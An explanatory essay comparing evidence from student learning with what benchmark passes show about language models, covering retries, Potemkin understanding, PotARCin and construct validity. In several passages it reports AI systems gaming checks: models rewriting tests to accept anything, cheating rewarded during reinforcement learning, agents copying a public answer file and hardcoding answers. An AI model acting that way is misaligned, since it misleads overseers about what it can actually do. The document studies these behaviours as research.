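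Training can reinforce correct attempts only if the model already makes some. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem that was too hard for it, its MATH500 score rose by only 9 points, much less than when it was rewarded for format alone. Likewise, a model that never produces a particular cheat can't be rewarded for it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore removed the cheats from the examples before the imitation stage. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the model could still easily rewrite the test. The model solved about 78% of the problems without cheating, the best result of any method they tried.

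## How far evidence about students applies to models

Pupils who type 1, 2, 3 until a tutoring program accepts a number and models that rewrite a test to accept anything are doing something similar. Likenesses of this kind suggest a general argument:

1. Students who retry a test without correctives can pass it without having the skill.
2. Tuning a model on visible tests resembles such retrying in the respects that matter.
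3. So a model's pass on those tests deserves the same doubt as the student's.

The first premise is well supported, but only as a claim about what can happen. In Gutmann's second trial, students with unlimited tries and no solution videos did much worse on the final test than the mastery group, but they probably learned something from retrying. A pass after many tries is a reason to check for the skill, but it doesn't show that the skill is missing.

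The second premise is harder to defend because a student's retries resemble some kinds of tuning more than others. "Tuning" can mean choosing a model by its score, training it on leaked answers, letting an agent rerun tests, or using reinforcement learning.

Even if both premises hold, the evidence about students gives a reason to doubt what a model's passing score shows, but not an estimate of how much to doubt it. The difference between those two groups of physics students doesn't predict how many hidden tests a compiler will fail. Researchers have measured such gaps in models directly, so the argument is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as proof that the gaps exist.

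### What "understanding" could mean

A teacher who says that a pupil understands subtraction might expect the pupil to do any of these things:

- solve altered problems, such as 63 − 38 after practising 52 − 27
- explain the method, including why it involves borrowing
- notice a mistake, for example that 52 − 27 can't be 35 because 35 + 27 is 62
- still be able to subtract a month later

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that when we judge that a student has understood a principle, we are predicting that the student could solve many different problems. Asking for an explanation lets us make that prediction quickly, without a long record of past answers.

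The shortcut works because these abilities usually go together in people. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that models can more easily have some without the others, because separate parts of the network can support each one. Its example is how Anthropic's Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one. That explanation correctly describes addition but not what the network did, so it is weaker evidence than a pupil's explanation would be.

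Researchers can also look for understanding inside the network. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Queloz and Beckmann say a model has "principled" understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and uses a compact circuit that connects them. This is similar to the difference between knowing the answer to 52 − 27 and knowing how to subtract. But they note that a model can have several circuits for one task, so finding a sound one doesn't guarantee that the model will use it on the next problem.

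### Performance in practice and learning

Psychologists have long distinguished what people can do during practice from what they have learned. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define *performance* as the temporary changes that a teacher can observe during or just after practice, and *learning* as relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Either can occur without the other.

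In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food. Its errors then quickly fell to about the level of the group that always had. The third group had learned the maze before day 11 but had no reason to show it.

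Practising one thing over and over usually raises scores quickly, but spreading practice out usually produces more lasting learning. A student who retakes the same quiz five times in ten minutes is doing the first kind of practice. Bjork (1999) warns that rapid improvement can mislead learners about how much they have learned.

The distinction between performance and learning partly applies to models. A coding agent's improvement during a job is like performance, because it can vanish when the job ends. Changes to the weights last longer, but learning in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense also requires transfer, and a model can permanently store one answer without being able to transfer anything to new problems.

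Models can have hidden ability too. Wang and colleagues got most of their small model's gain on MATH500 by rewarding it merely for putting an answer in the required format, so much of the ability was probably there before, as with the rats. Both people and models can also benefit from practice after they have succeeded. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 study in which people who kept studying word lists they could already recall remembered more of the words up to 28 days later. Wang and colleagues' model kept improving on other problems after it was matching the answer key on its one training problem nearly every time.

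A model's weights don't fade over a month as a student's memory can, so retesting the same model later reveals little. The nearest equivalent to a delayed retest is to test the model again after further training. Wang and colleagues' model, for example, got worse at school science questions after training on 1,209 mathematics problems.

### When help raises practice grades but not skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that shows how much practice scores can differ from unaided skill. The trial involved nearly 1,000 high school students in mathematics classes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with an interface like ordinary ChatGPT, and a second used a version, prepared with input from teachers, that gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only the textbook and notes.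 All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice grades compared with control | Exam grades compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The higher practice grades in both AI groups did not carry over to the exam. Students who used the ordinary chatbot got lower exam grades, which Bastani and colleagues attribute to their using it as a "crutch". The hints more than doubled practice grades but produced no visible gain in what students could do alone.

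AI help doesn't always have this effect. In an experiment with 274 participants (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*), people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The effect seems to depend on whether the help leaves the learner some of the work.

The trial was about help rather than retries, but it resembles what happened when Chen and colleagues' agents could read a file of public answers. The agents' public scores overstated how well they did on private data, because they had relied partly on the file. The students' 17% loss relative to the control group presumably came from missed practice, whereas an agent that copies answers is no less able afterwards. It would have to be trained to suffer a comparable loss. When Khalifa and colleagues rewarded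 cheating during training, some models stopped using correct methods that they already had.

### Why a short exam might not work for a model

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt a model's pass, which doesn't depend on retries. It argues that a short exam works for people, even though it covers only a few of the endless cases a concept applies to, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

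Suppose pupils who can't subtract make only two kinds of mistake. Some always take the smaller digit from the larger. Others borrow but forget to reduce the tens. Both groups get 35 for 52 − 27, so this one question is enough to show that a pupil who answers 25 is using the right method. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions that rules out every wrong method in this way a *keystone*.

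In their notation, an interpretation f labels every possible statement about a concept as valid or invalid, f* is the correct interpretation, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of questions such that any f in Fₕ that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model that agrees with f* on S but not everywhere has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend. In the subtraction example, such a model might have stored the answer to 52 − 27 but be unable to do any other subtraction.

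Mancoridis and colleagues show that a human exam is valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam can also catch mistakes that people don't make. It is enough that no wrong interpretation a model might have would lead it to answer every keystone question correctly. Even if an exam doesn't meet this condition, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of its questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But that score may not predict how well the model does on other kinds of task.

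Retries can make an exam weaker evidence about people too. A short exam is good evidence about pupils partly because they haven't seen it before and so haven't memorized its answers, but a pupil who has taken the same quiz five times may have done so.

### What the Potemkin study measured

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, the questions that would show understanding if a person answered them correctly. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. When they had to say whether something was an example, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, or about 28% wrong answers.

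In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled in a blank in a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues tested no people for comparison. Both points are fair. The study argues from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but it didn't measure how often people do. The post also halves all the study's failure rates to undo a doubling that the study applied only to the rates for recognising examples, so the 40% figures should not be halved.

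Another objection is that one correct definition is too weak a test. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required models to classify several examples correctly, then checked whether they got ten more right. The extra requirement helped only modestly. However, ten in a row is a hard standard, since a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would meet it only 35% of the time.

The models also judged their own work. Each produced an example of a concept, or a counterexample, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The judgement contradicted what the model had set out to produce about 11% of the time overall, about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. So models that could all define the concepts differed greatly in how well they recognised their own mistakes.

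Queloz and Beckmann reply that failures like the rhyme don't prove that a model lacks understanding, since GPT-4o could explain the rule and spot the error. A model may have a sound mechanism that other mechanisms override. They cite a small model that learned to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. One group of researchers concluded from its errors that it had no accurate street map. A later study recovered an accurate map from inside the network and traced the errors to the part that located the taxi on it.

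That distinction helps a developer who wants to repair the model, but not a passenger who needs the correct turn. Queloz and Beckmann also describe the reverse case, in which a model classified film reviews reliably but relied on actors' names. Its correct answers gave a false impression of its skill, because swapping in another actor often reversed the classification.

### Tests on newer models

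The models in the Potemkin study are now old. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, repeated the idea with five later ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each of 400 public puzzles, they added five tasks:

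- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models solved 63 to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58%. Their ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest ordinary puzzles (63.4%, compared with 87.6% for Claude) but did about as well as Claude on the full set of tasks (38.6%, compared with 37.6%).

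Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five independent tasks 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. Models also vary from run to run. GPT-5.4 passed the full set on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were common to both. To separate this variation from real differences between the abilities, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed completely. They found a failure in 25.5% of trials when they tested five different abilities once each, and in 20.2% when they tested one ability five times. Repeating one kind of question would therefore have exposed most of the failures.

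Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence of potemkin-like failure, but the figure was almost bound to be low because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program. The cases do show that a model can write a rule correctly and then break it, but they don't show how often this happens. The models did each task in a new conversation, without the program they had written, whereas a person would normally remember the rule.

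On 50 new puzzles written by the researchers, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. The new puzzles were probably harder than the public ones, and at least one of the models had seen some of the public ones in training, so the drop in scores may reflect both greater difficulty and less familiarity. There was no proper human comparison here either. The team kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, but did not measure how people do on the five tasks.

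Other results are mixed. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three recent models each made five attempts at physics in altered worlds, and none of the 15 attempts met every criterion. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models were nearly perfect on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, and usually gave sound reasons.

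*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) bears more directly on tuning. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took nearly the same position each time they answered a question, averaging 1.06 effective positions per question. Models that researchers had trained further on narrow material were less consistent, with up to 2.3 times as many. This fits the worry that narrow tuning can damage untested abilities. But the two least consistent models had also become 16 to 20 points worse at grade-school mathematics, so their inconsistency may reflect general damage.

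It is also unsettled how much models' errors differ from people's. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) found that geometric concepts that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too (a correlation of 0.75). But two solvers can find the same question hard and get it wrong in different ways. In an example from *CogGym* (2026), people and models were told that 15, 39 and 35 belong to a set. Only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely to belong, while three recent models answered in every run that it was, because all the numbers are odd. Neither answer is wrong, and the researchers chose the example because the disagreement was large. Still, an examiner who assumes that solvers generalise as people do would misjudge these models.

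### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

The Potemkin argument is part of a wider question about *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a test is supposed to measure. Retries can inflate a score, but if construct validity is poor, even a first-try score can be misleading.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

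A benchmark can be valid for a narrow claim and not for a broad one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of solving grade-school mathematics problems, but think the claim that it tests logical reasoning needs more support. They also warn about reusing human exams to test models. Exams taken without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger ones.

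A good test can lack a written defence, so the review doesn't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. Its reviewers agreed only moderately with one another, and it left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a check borrowed from the social sciences. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate more closely with each other than with scores for other abilities. This could help expose tuning, because a model tuned to one benchmark should score unusually well on that benchmark but not on the others. The check would miss a model tuned to all of them.

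### Differences between students and models

A pass on a public test is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student, partly because the model may have memorized the questions in training. A Qwen model could complete many MATH500 problems from their opening words, whereas doctors who retook a licensing exam gained almost nothing from seeing the same questions again. This concern doesn't apply to a private task written after the model's training.

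Models can also make far more attempts than students. A student in Keller's course might take 50 tests in a semester, while Wang and colleagues' model made 1,024 attempts at one problem in every training step. If a wrong method has a 0.1% chance of passing on each independent try, it has about a 5% chance of passing at least once in 50 tries and is practically certain to pass in 10,000. With a sound proof checker, however, a proof that passes is valid regardless of how many attempts were made.

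A student may learn from a failed attempt, but a model that a developer samples repeatedly does not. In reinforcement learning, the model can have the advantage, because a student can ignore corrective instruction, while the training program updates the model's weights regardless. But the update can reinforce a shortcut as easily as a skill.

Fatigue and motive mainly complicate the evidence about students. A tired or bored student may fail a quiz despite having the skill, and pupils may game a tutor out of frustration. A model that starts each attempt from the same prompt doesn't get tired, so fatigue can't explain its failures or limit its trial and error. Few students will make hundreds of attempts at one question. Instructions can have some of the same effects on a model as motive has on a student. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, tended to exploit the score sooner when the simulated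 user was insistent rather than encouraging.

A model's developer can also learn from the test, by seeing the score and keeping whatever raises it. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen in good faith, because techniques developed to improve scores on a popular benchmark become suited to it. A student retaking a quiz has nobody in this role, so a closer parallel is the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied, where teachers prepared each new class for the test. The developer's role gives more reason to doubt what a model's passing score shows, but the image tests and Kaggle competitions show that the resulting inflation can be small.

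### From classroom findings to tests on models

Findings about students can still suggest hypotheses about models. The pupils Koretz and colleagues studied did as well on a parallel form of the test they had prepared for, but worse when the kinds of question changed. A model tuned to a benchmark might likewise do as well on reworded questions but worse on tasks like the five in PotARCin. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, practising on three different questions worked better than repeating one. Wu and colleagues' comparison of varied and repeated programming problems suggests the same is true of models, at least when they learn by imitation.

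In Bastani and colleagues' trial, hints did students less harm than answers did, so failure messages that omit the expected answer might stop agents from fitting their programs to particular tests. Askarbekuly and colleagues saw hardcoded answers disappear after they made a change like this, but they made three other changes at the same time.

Only tests on models can show whether these effects occur in models and how large they are. Such tests can be better than classroom experiments in one respect, because a researcher can start with two identical copies of a model. One copy could train against a visible test suite, while the other trains for just as long on different problems that require the same skill. The researcher would then give both copies held-out tests, tasks in new formats and a test of whether they detect their own mistakes, and repeat all three after further training on something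 else.

The result would apply most directly to that model and tuning method, and might not hold for others. For instance, training on the single sail problem helped a small Qwen model far more than a Llama model.
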